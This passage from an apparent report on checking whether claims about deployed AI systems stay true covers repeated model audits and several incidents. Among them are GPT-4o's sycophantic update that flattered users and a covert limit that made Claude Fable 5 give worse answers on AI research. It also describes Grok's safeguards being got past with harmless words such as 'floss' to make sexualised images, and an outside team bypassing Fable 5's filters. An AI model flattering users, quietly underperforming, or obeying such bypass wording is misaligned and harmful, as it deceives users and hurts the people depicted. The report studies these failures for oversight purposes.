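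Specificity was much higher in Dublin. At the false-alarm rate in the company's test, the hospital would have had about 430 false alarms, but it had six. The hospital's version may have used a stricter threshold for raising an alert, which would also help explain the missed embolisms. Alternatively, the company's test may have contained unusually difficult scans. O'Herlihy and colleagues do not report the threshold, so it isn't clear whether the two tests used the same configuration.

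The company's test also excluded scans with motion artifacts or severe metal artifacts, according to a 2025 document from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices. In the test of a newer version, the company excluded only scans with an inadequate field of view, and reported a sensitivity of 91.7% on 498 cases. Excluding distorted scans therefore may not have made much difference, although the newer version may be more accurate on them.

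The Dublin figure could itself be too high. The researchers used the original radiology reports as the correct answers, and the radiologists had received the tool's alerts. An embolism that both the tool and the radiologist missed doesn't count as a miss.

Overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the tool was right on 99.6% of the scans it analysed and a tool that never raised an alert would have been right on 99.3%. The hospital still seems to have benefited. Radiologists reported an unexpected embolism on 0.63% of scans, up from 0.35% in the same months of 2022, though part of the increase may have come from their looking more carefully.

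The tool did not analyse 21.3% of eligible scans. Three of these contained an embolism, so it found only 60% of all reported embolisms. Much of the gap came from a fault in how the hospital's system selected and forwarded scans. Only 38% of heart artery scans, for example, reached the tool and got a result. The hospital corrected the fault near the end of the study, after contacting the company.

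Hospitals can catch this kind of failure without any labels by counting how many scans of each type get a result. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, does this for 17 imaging algorithms of its own. The weekly counts for two of them fell to zero. In one case, the routing software no longer recognised a type of scan because its description had changed. A similar count in Dublin could have revealed the missing heart scans within weeks. It would not have shown that the tool failed to detect a third of the embolisms in the scans it did analyse, because that requires someone to read the scans.

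## Repeated audits of the same commercial models

The most direct way to find out whether an audit result still holds is to run the same audit again. Several research groups have done this with commercial language models since 2023, after two weeks to a year. The results usually differed, but the difference could come from the model, how the provider served it, the scoring or chance.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

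By the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI still offered through its API. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% in the March version to 51.1% in the June version, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's programs that passed the tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

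The fall in programming scores came from the format of the replies. The June version put marks around its code to format it for display on a web page, and these marks stopped the programs from running. After the researchers removed everything except the code, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% of the March ones. That gain is only nine problems and could be due to chance, but it is not a decline. Format can also produce an apparent improvement. In a task where other software had to read GPT-4's answers, the success rate rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the software couldn't read the format of the March version's answers.

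Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) disputed the result on prime numbers in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointing out that the first version of the paper had tested only primes. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". A model that always gives the same answer scores 100% or 0% on a test containing only primes, whether or not it can identify them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that nobody had shown a loss of ability.

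Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from this balanced test. The March version recognised about 70% of the composites, so it wasn't answering "prime" every time. The choice of numbers probably explains the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about four in five are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. The March version could apparently recognise composites with small factors but not those with only large ones.

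The prompt told the model to think step by step, but the June version rarely showed any steps, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to four. Without that instruction, the March version was right only 59.6% of the time. A customer who relied on this prompt got worse answers, even if a different prompt might have restored their quality. A claim about accuracy therefore has to include the prompt and the required format, or a later checker can't tell whether it is still true.

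Chen and colleagues also measured how much the answers varied by chance, though only for opinion questions. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to these questions changed, compared with 2.8% between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version. An average can also hide changes in individual answers. On a US medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the new version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

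The March and June versions had separate dated names, so the study compared two versions of a model and did not show that either one had changed.

### One investment decision over 13 months

Facchini tested whether a dated model version stays the same. In each test, a model read a short pitch for an AI language-learning tool and decided whether to invest and how much, in euros. The pitch stayed the same, but the founder had one of 36 names and one of six universities. Each model judged all 216 combinations 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total, most of them for additional pitches in the last round.

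The main measure is the elite-education premium, the extra money for founders who attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua instead of the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. Facchini doesn't claim that this premium is unfair, and chose it because it is large and common to all the models. To compare runs, Facchini divides it by the standard deviation of the amounts:

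*d* = (average for elite founders − average for the others) / standard deviation

Of the four models tested in 2025, only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under the same name a year later. Facchini sent it identical text, and its premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37, or from about 17,000 to 13,000 euros. In an exploratory analysis, the fall came almost entirely from the two American universities, where the premium for Harvard over Utah dropped from about 29,000 to 18,000 euros. An advantage of 0.30 for French names over white American names disappeared.

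Facchini measured nine such effects, including those of the founder's gender and origin. In a joint test of all nine, changes this large would have had a probability of 0.005 if none of the effects had really changed. But none of the nine changes was significant on its own under the strictest analysis. This analysis treats the founder's name as the independent unit, for the same reason that Kaplan counted questions and not paraphrases, and applies the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are several tests. The correction raises the *p*-value from 0.015 to 0.131 for French names and from 0.084 to 0.585 for the education premium.

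These results are consistent with each other, because several moderate changes can be very unlikely in combination even if each could be due to chance. The study was also too small to settle whether the education premium had changed. With 36 names, it had an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.18, so it would often miss a real fall of 0.10. An analysis that treats all the calls as independent finds a significant fall (*p* = 0.029), but its result applies only to these names. An auditor could reasonably conclude that the model's treatment of founders had changed, but not that any particular effect had.

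### How much results vary in five weeks

Facchini ran the same test again five weeks after the second round to judge whether the year's change was unusual. The education premium for GPT-4.1 was 0.38, almost the same as before. The education premium had changed about ten times as much over the year as it did over those five weeks. But the effects for women, Latin American names and Kurdish names changed less than twice as much over the year as over the five weeks, so they may just vary from run to run.

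Four other models were available under the same name in both rounds. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Large showed no change that remained significant after correction. The results for the other two are harder to interpret.

Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88, a larger change in five weeks than GPT-4.1 had shown in a year, and this change did remain significant after correction. The model label and settings were the same, but the share of answers that were exactly 420,000 euros rose from 4.7% to 28.2%. In the October run, the first fifth of the calls took 48 minutes and the rest took 18. Anthropic's systems may have been working differently during part of that run, and Facchini can't say whether the change lasted.

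GPT-5.6 Sol's premium fell from 0.34 to 0.17. Facchini treats the fall as instability rather than evidence of an update, because the premium had risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run.

The October run is not a perfect null test, because a provider can change a model in five weeks. One repeat per model is also too few to show how much GPT-4.1 normally varies. A fall of 0.10 is large if the model usually moves by 0.01, but it means little if the model sometimes moves as much as GPT-5.6 Sol did in one afternoon's calls.

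### When a successor takes over

For the models that had disappeared, Facchini tested the successors. The table shows the education premium in euros and in standard deviations.

| Older model → successor | Premium in euros | Premium in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 12,966 → 24,987 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → 3.7 Flash | 32,141 → 21,051 | 0.42 → 0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 → V4 Pro | 31,421 → 75,055 | 0.24 → 0.77 |
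| Mistral Large 2411 → 2512 | 24,084 → 19,691 | 0.23 → 0.51 |

The two measures agree clearly only for DeepSeek. Mistral's successor model gave elite founders a smaller advantage in euros than its predecessor did, but its amounts varied much less, so the premium relative to that variation was more than twice as large. An auditor who chose the measure after seeing the results could report either an improvement or a deterioration.

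DeepSeek's bias also shifted from the amount awarded towards the decision to fund at all. The older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who got money, the elite advantage shrank from about 30,000 to 9,000 euros. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have seen the bias fall by more than two-thirds, although the overall advantage had more than doubled.

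The joint test found differences in all four pairs, but for the education premium only DeepSeek's change remained significant after correction across all the pairs. Facchini also can't fully separate the effect of a new model from that of a year's delay, because only the OpenAI models ran on the same day. The other three comparisons use one result from September 2025 and one from September 2026, and by the later date the provider might also have been serving the older model differently.

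A third study tested whether the premium depended on the business. In October 2026, six models judged six pitches, including a bookkeeping tool and a physiotherapy app. The premium was positive in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and statistically clear in 33. The other three all involved GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that the preference is widespread, at least for this kind of task. The size of the premium was much less consistent. For each of the other five models, the largest premium was 1.6 to 2.7 times the smallest. This is more than the difference between years for GPT-4.1, whose 2025 premium was about 1.3 times its 2026 premium.

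An auditor who rewrote the pitch between rounds could therefore have produced a bigger change than Facchini found over a year. Some of the variation between pitches may be variation over time, because every model received the pitches in the same order.

### Changing configuration labels

Ristea and Mavroudis surveyed OpenAI's configuration labels, called system fingerprints, by collecting 69,600 responses under six model names between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They used one account, one prompt and the same settings throughout, so differences in the labels should come from OpenAI's side.

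The number of distinct labels per model name ranged from 37 for gpt-4o-2024-05-13 to 223 for the alias gpt-4.1. No label covered more than 18.8% of the responses for any model name. The version that Facchini tested, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, had 163 labels, and the most common covered 8.4% of its responses.

The labels contain some information about the model. The alias gpt-4o, which OpenAI was then directing to the August 2024 version, shared 121 of its 137 labels with that version and none with the May and November 2024 versions. But OpenAI doesn't document exactly what a label covers.

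Ristea and Mavroudis did not compare the answers given under different labels, so their survey doesn't show whether behaviour changed with the label. Facchini's results suggest that many of the differences don't matter for the education premium. If the labels varied as much in the autumn as in the spring, each of the two later runs on GPT-4.1 combined answers from many configurations, and the results were still 0.37 and 0.38.

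This variety also makes a changed label a poor trigger for a new audit. If no label appears on more than 8.4% of responses, two responses chosen at random will share a label at most 8.4% of the time. An organisation that followed Facchini's advice to start an audit whenever the label changed would be auditing almost constantly. It would learn more by recording the label with every probe and checking whether failures are more common under some labels than others. This may not remain possible, since OpenAI now marks the labels as deprecated and omits them from its newer interface.

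One experiment may have detected an abrupt change in a dated version. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used gpt-4o-2024-08-06 to evaluate AI agents that adapt to its judgments. The main effect averaged 1.176 over eight repetitions in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight repetitions in June. The paper reports that the procedure and model name were the same, and concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. Chance can't explain the difference, but exact zeros in every repetition could also mean that the replies had a new format that the scoring software misread, as happened with GPT-4's code in 2023. That would still be a change in the model's output, but a much smaller one than the scores suggest.

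### Differences between the chat product and the API

Most audits use the API because it is easy to automate, while most people use a website or an app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the API with ChatGPT in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user interested in conspiracy theories or showing early signs of mania. The researchers used each of 14 opening messages with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both through the API and in ChatGPT. For the API, they chose the model names that OpenAI says correspond to the models in ChatGPT.

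Two research assistants marked each reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per turn.

| Model and access | Harmful behaviour | Helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 7.40 | 2.39 |
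| GPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| GPT-5, ChatGPT | 2.26 | 3.22 |

Testing GPT-4o only through the API would have overestimated its harmful behaviour in ChatGPT by about 70%. For GPT-5, the difference in harmful behaviour between the API and ChatGPT is small enough that it could be due to chance. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o's suggestions to seek help peaked around the fourth turn and then became rarer, while GPT-5's became more common towards the end of the conversation. A test that stopped after a few turns would therefore have given a misleading comparison of the two models.

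Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from October 2025 with results from August, shortly after GPT-5's release. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. In October the ratio was roughly reversed. The August conversations came from SpiralBench, an earlier benchmark by one of the co-authors, and for this comparison the only grader was GPT-5 itself. Differences between the two projects could therefore explain part of the change, but probably not all of it, because GPT-4o's results were about the same in both months.

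The endpoint, gpt-5-chat-latest, is an alias for whichever version ChatGPT currently uses. The comparison shows how quickly a safety result for such an alias can become outdated, but it is not evidence that OpenAI changed a version it had promised to keep fixed.

The sample is small, with 14 conversations for each combination of model and access type. The two human graders agreed only moderately, with correlations between their scores of 0.41 for individual behaviours and 0.52 for the harmful and helpful totals. The correlation was 0.68 for suggestions to seek help but only 0.09 for harmful advice, so changes in harmful advice would be very hard to track with this method. The main differences between models and access types appeared in each human grader's scores and in GPT-5's.

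A larger study, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), avoided a long delay between tests by sending each question to the website and the API within seconds. It tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on questions from nine benchmarks, asking each question five times in a new chat with personalisation switched off. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and repeated answers were more consistent. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API.

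The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the website. They added published system prompts that reportedly came from the chat products, and varied the randomness and the amount of reasoning. Some of these changes affected the answers, but none reliably eliminated the difference. The cause remains unknown because the published prompts may be incomplete and the providers don't confirm that the website and the API use exactly the same model.

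Models can look better or worse through the API than on the web. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to rate the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific claim about ethnic groups from 0 to 100. In November 2025, GPT-4.1's average was 35 through the API and 13 on the web. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro's was 15 through the API and 36 on the web. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 web tests but gave a score of 25 every time through the API. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) found that seven models showed less hostility on psychological questionnaires through the API than in their chat products. A checker therefore can't use a standard correction to estimate website results from API results.

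A model's web and API versions can also change separately. Scarso and colleagues found that Grok 4's web scores ranged from 10 to 92 in late October 2025 and settled at 70 to 75 about two weeks later, while its API average stayed at 24.8. They attribute the change to an unannounced update. The update may have switched the website to a different model, since Grok 4 Fast scored 70 through the API later that month. An auditor who repeated only the API test would have missed the change.

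### What repeated audits cannot show about the cause

The studies agree that a result can become outdated within weeks, and that the model's name alone does not reliably show when this happens. Some rule out other explanations much better than others.

| Comparison | Interval | What the name referred to | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Chen and colleagues) | 3 months | Two dated versions | Strict rules about format |
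| GPT-4.1 (Facchini) | 12 months | One dated version | Variation between runs |
| GPT-4o as evaluator (*A Diagnostic Framework*) | 1 month | One dated version | Misread replies |
| GPT-5 through the API (Kirgis and colleagues) | 2 months | An alias for the current version | Differences between two projects |
| Grok on the web (Scarso and colleagues) | 2 weeks | A website | None likely for so large a shift |

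These studies can't show how often commercial models change, because researchers are more likely to write about a surprising reversal than about a test that gave the same result twice. Researchers also found some of the changes by accident, such as the new refusals that Huang noticed in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Still, Chen and colleagues mention an earlier project that tracked ChatGPT on common benchmarks and mostly found shifts below 5%. Facchini cites a study in which an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 showed largely the same biases in management decisions.

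Two measurements also can't show when a change happened, or whether it happened once or many times. GPT-4.1's premium could have fallen in a single update in October 2025, drifted slowly, or risen and fallen several times. Facchini has no record from OpenAI of which model answered in the 2025 run, and the evidence that it was GPT-4.1 comes from the program that sent the requests. Even if the model name was right, Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI changed the way it served the model or replaced the model itself.

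Sending requests at the same time solves this problem for some questions. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) checks whether resellers provide the level of reasoning that customers pay for. In identical tests of three models on four dates, about two weeks apart, the difference in accuracy between two levels of reasoning kept changing. A checker who compared a reseller with earlier results might therefore blame the reseller for a change at the original provider. To avoid this, the method sends both requests in each pair to the same service at the same time. The comparison of websites and APIs by Wang and colleagues has the same strength. But nobody can do this with last year's version of a model once the provider has withdrawn it.

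For future audits over time, Facchini recommends alternating between models instead of testing them one after another, randomising the order of the pitches and recording the configuration label with every request. A checker could also include an open model run on their own computer with fixed weights and software. If the open model's results change too, the fault probably lies in the prompts, the scoring or the judge. If they stay the same while the commercial model's results change by more than their usual variation, the change is probably on the provider's side. The checker would still need the provider's records to find out whether the provider changed the weights, a filter or the system prompt.

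## Incidents in which a claim failed after release

Repeated audits can show that a system has changed, but rarely why. After a public failure, the company or a regulator sometimes explains the cause, using internal records that outside auditors don't have. These accounts also help show what testing before release covered, who noticed the failure, and whether continuous verification would have caught it sooner.

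### An update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

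OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had passed several kinds of check. The model did well on test sets covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because the other results were good.

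None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy, and the A/B test may have favoured it. Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers. The A/B test relied partly on the same ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well on it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

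Repeating the existing tests every hour would not have helped, because they would have kept giving the same good results. A test for sycophancy could have detected the change quickly. Suppose the update raised the share of test conversations in which the model endorsed a bad idea from 10% to 30%. The betting test described earlier would need about two dozen conversations to detect that change. If the rate had risen only to 12%, it would need about 1,400. The real change was large enough for users to notice within days, so a daily test would plausibly have raised an alarm on the first day, about two days before OpenAI acted. Running the same test before release could have kept the change from reaching users.

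An outside checker would have had to test ChatGPT itself, because OpenAI deployed the update there. The checker could not have relied on an announcement, because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good, and to announce subtle updates too.

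### Faults in Anthropic's serving software

Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of hardware and aims for the same quality on all of them. In August and September 2025, three faults in its serving software made some answers worse. The table summarises the account in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
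| Out-of-place characters appeared in answers, such as Thai in English text | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of the next token | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4–12 September |

Before deploying such changes, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety tests, and tried the changes on small groups of users. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't start investigating until late August. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the company had identified the causes by 12 September.

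The first fault initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Suppose a model normally fails 20% of a test's questions, and the fault raises this to 40% for the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8% of requests, the overall failure rate rises to 20.16%, and the betting test would need roughly 370,000 probes to detect the change. If it affects 16%, the overall failure rate rises to 23.2%, and the test would need about 1,000 probes.

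Continuous verification would therefore probably have missed the fault for most of August, but could have detected it within a day or two of the change on 29 August. That might have brought the fix forward by a few days. The checker would also have needed to spread its probes over many conversations, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay on it.

The fault with out-of-place characters would have been easier to catch with a test that looked for them. English questions should almost never produce Thai characters, so even a few are a clear warning. If one answer in 1,000 contained them, 3,000 test questions would have a 95% chance of producing at least one. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

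Another advantage of probes is that engineers can freely read the answers to test questions they sent themselves. Anthropic's privacy rules limit engineers' access to users' conversations, which made the complaints harder to investigate. A proof that the weights were unchanged would not have helped, because the faults were in the software around the model.

Anthropic had promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users, but in April 2026 it had to explain another month of complaints, this time about its coding agent Claude Code. According to a blog post, ice-ice-bear's *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (2026), the causes were changed default settings, a caching bug and one line in a system prompt. These changes affected products built around the model and not the API, so even frequent API probes would have missed them. A better review before release might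 have caught at least the caching bug. InfoQ (2026) reports that when Anthropic later ran its code-review tool on the faulty changes, Opus 4.7 found the bug if it could see enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

### Outside tests of Grok's new restrictions

Grok is an AI system developed by xAI, a sister company of the social network X. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes three ways to use it: through a chatbot inside X, by addressing the public @Grok account in a discussion, or through a separate app and website. From about April 2025, the public account could edit images. On 23 and 24 December, a new button made it easier to edit any picture on X, including other people's.

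Within days, users were making sexualised images of real women and children. The companies told the commissioner that they became aware of the problem on 28 December, and that some users got past the safeguards with innocuous words such as "paint" or "floss". The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children.

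The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The Canadian commissioner concluded that the image tool had launched without proper safeguards.

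The failure became known quickly, but xAI and X were slower to respond. On 9 January, 12 days after the companies learned of the problem, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers, as Fortune (2026) reported. On 14 January, X announced technical measures against editing images of real people in revealing clothing. Continuous verification could not have shortened this delay. Tests of the editing feature in the spring of 2025 might have revealed the weakness months earlier, but tests limited to a fixed list of explicit requests would have missed requests that used words like "floss".

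Outside testers could check the new restrictions as soon as X announced them. *Grok still produces sexualized images*, published in the Irish Examiner, reports a test by nine Reuters reporters. They gave the Grok chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, often telling it that the person pictured had not consented. They used their own photographs and did not request full nudity or sex acts, so they could test the safeguard without harming a stranger or producing the most dangerous material.

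Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%). On 27 and 28 January, it did so for 29 of 43 (67%). The difference could be due to chance, and xAI didn't explain what, if anything, it had changed between the two rounds. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every prompt when given the same or nearly identical ones, so the requests were not unusually hard to recognise as inappropriate.

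In the reporters' tests, Grok failed to produce the requested images 24 times, but described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases. In other cases it didn't answer, gave a generic error or showed a different person. Counting all 24 as refusals would have credited the safeguards with what may have been technical failures.

It is harder to say whether the results contradicted X's claim. Euronews (2026) describes the measures as applying to Grok in general, while the UK regulator Ofcom (2026) refers only to the public Grok account. Reuters found that this account had stopped producing sexualised images on the earlier scale, while the chatbot still made them on request. X announced further restrictions in places where such content is illegal, but didn't name the places. A tester therefore couldn't tell which products and countries the claim covered.

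Samples of Grok's images also gave mixed results. The research organisation AI Forensics found that over half of the images it sampled around the end of December showed people in minimal clothing, and that the share fell to nearly 10% by 13–14 January. But Euronews also reports an AI Forensics analysis in which the overwhelming majority of user-generated content in mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. The two January results probably describe different sets of images, so neither can be generalised to Grok as a whole.

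Regulators have struggled to establish whether the safeguards now work. X told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that by 6 March 2026 it had removed 126 abusive posts reported by Canadian users. xAI could not give such a figure for the separate app and website because it had no reliable way to count. In June, the commissioner acknowledged that the companies had added several layers of safeguards but found that they had not shown that the safeguards were effective. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation in January that was still open in December. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was also still open in October, when the regulator narrowed it to illegal content.

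The investigators also have to deal with unbound claims. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that it is still unclear which version of Grok produced the images and which version was meant to fix the problem.

### A new filter around Fable 5

When Anthropic restored access to Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, earlier refusal test results became outdated even though the model had apparently not changed. The company's announcement mentions only a new safety classifier. *Same model, different safeguards* (Nachez) reports that Anthropic describes Fable 5's safeguards as a layer applied while the model runs, separate from its weights.

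Before the release on 9 June, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards and deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. By 12 June, the US government knew that an outside team, from Amazon, had found a way to bypass the safeguards. The safeguards had failed to block something they were supposed to block, though the practical danger may have been small, because Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

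The filter changes in July and August made over-refusal rates from launch week outdated. A test of Amazon's technique from that week would also have become outdated, making the safeguards look weaker than they were after 1 July.

The fallback model that answers blocked requests can also differ. Anthropic named Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity requests in June and Opus 5 for biology requests in August, so a test of what information users end up getting has to cover both models.

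Anthropic announced these changes with dates, so customers didn't need continuous verification to discover them and could have repeated the tests on those days. Regular probes would still have helped customers measure the effect on their own work, because Anthropic didn't say in its announcement how many more harmless coding requests the new filter blocks.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also covertly limited the model's use for AI research. The company reversed the policy by 10 June, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". If a system gives a worse answer instead of refusing, counting refusals won't reveal the restriction, so the checker also has to measure the quality of answers to legitimate requests.

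### Regulators' action on claimed accuracy

Some claims fail after release because they were wrong from the start. Workado, a US company, sold a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI system had written a text. The company advertised an accuracy of over 98% on all kinds of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, challenged this claim in April 2025.

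In *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the FTC alleged that the model behind the company's tool had learned to classify only academic writing, while customers mostly submitted marketing text. Its accuracy on non-academic text written by AI was allegedly about 53%. A high score on academic writing therefore wouldn't have supported the claim customers relied on. The company settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

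An FTC official said that the tool "did no better than a coin toss". If the 53% is the share of AI-written texts that the tool recognised, checking that comparison also requires the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flagged. A coin toss would flag half of each. A tool that flagged 53% of AI-written texts and only 5% of human-written ones would be much better than a coin toss, though still far from 98% accurate.

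A single test on the right kind of text could have exposed the problem without repeated checks. At 53% accuracy, the tool would misclassify about nine of 20 AI-written marketing texts. A tool that was 98% accurate would have less than a 1% chance of misclassifying three or more of the 20.

The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. Workado may advertise the effectiveness of its detection tools only if it has reliable evidence that is sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness. It must keep this evidence and describe it on its website within a day of making a claim. Timeliness matters because an unchanged detector can become less accurate when new AI models write differently. The FTC says the company must have the evidence when it makes the claim. The FTC does not set a schedule for new tests, so the order does not require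 continuous verification.

In 2024, the Texas attorney general had settled with Pieces Technologies over similar claims about how rarely its AI tool, sold to hospitals for summarising patient records, made things up. Hospitals would find it hard to check a claim that such errors are extremely rare. To support a rate of at most one serious error in 100,000 summaries, experts would have to read about 300,000 without finding any.

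### Meta and the regulators' searches

A provider that can see which checks a regulator makes can fix the problems those checks would find and leave the rest. The best-known example involves Meta's Ad Library, a search tool rather than an AI model, which lets regulators and researchers look for fraudulent advertisements on Meta's platforms. Godinot and colleagues recount a 2025 Reuters report on how Meta dealt with Japanese regulators who were investigating scams.

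According to the report, Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that the regulators searched for, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found. This made the platform look cleaner and helped Meta avoid a crackdown without paying to verify all its advertisers.

The deletions protected some users, but they made the regulators' searches a poor measure of the remaining risk. Suppose 10% of all advertisements are scams, and the regulators' searches cover 2% of advertisements, 10% of which are also scams. If the company deletes every scam those searches would find, the regulators will see none, but the overall rate will fall only to about 9.8%.

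Repeating the same searches every week would only have strengthened the false impression. The regulators could have compared results for old search terms with results for new ones, as one can with published probes. They could also have used evidence that Meta couldn't alter in advance, such as reports from victims or banks.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) cites several sources of this kind: outside evidence, Meta's replies to requests for information, and complaints passed on by regulators in three countries. The Commission found that millions of scam advertisements had appeared billions of times in the EU, and that the risk had stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk reports. Meta can still contest these preliminary findings. They concern its measures against scams in Europe, so they don't confirm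 the report about Japan.

### Failures and successes that leave no report

People noticed several of these failures because the symptoms were easy to see, such as flattery, Thai words in an English answer or sexualised images on a public website. Other failures have no obvious symptom. If a system's violation rate on a rare kind of dangerous request rises from 1% to 3%, few users will see a violation, and those who wanted the harmful answer have no reason to report it. Because the known cases include only failures that somebody found, they can't show how long failures usually last.

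Case reports also contain little information about how often checks succeed. Suppose one company prepares 100 faulty updates and its tests stop 95 of them, while another prepares five and its tests stop none. The public sees five failures from each. To compare the companies' tests, an outsider would need to know how many faulty updates each had stopped before release.

People can also easily overestimate what continuous verification would have caught, because they now know which test to write. It probably would have caught the sycophancy in GPT-4o, since OpenAI had discussed that risk before the update. It is less certain to have caught the compiler bug in Anthropic's software, which appeared only under certain conditions. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so a checker who didn't know what to look for could easily have dismissed the errors as chance.

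Researchers who change a model themselves can count how many of those changes a test detects. Companies could do the same by introducing known faults into a copy of their service. In 2025, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions of its software from broken ones, but its post-mortem gives no detection rate for them.

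## What practitioners, provider documents and laws say

A company may have a good test for changes in an AI system's behaviour but not use it because it lacks staff, access or a reason to pay for the work. Contracts and laws could make up for this, but so far they rarely do.

### What practitioners find difficult

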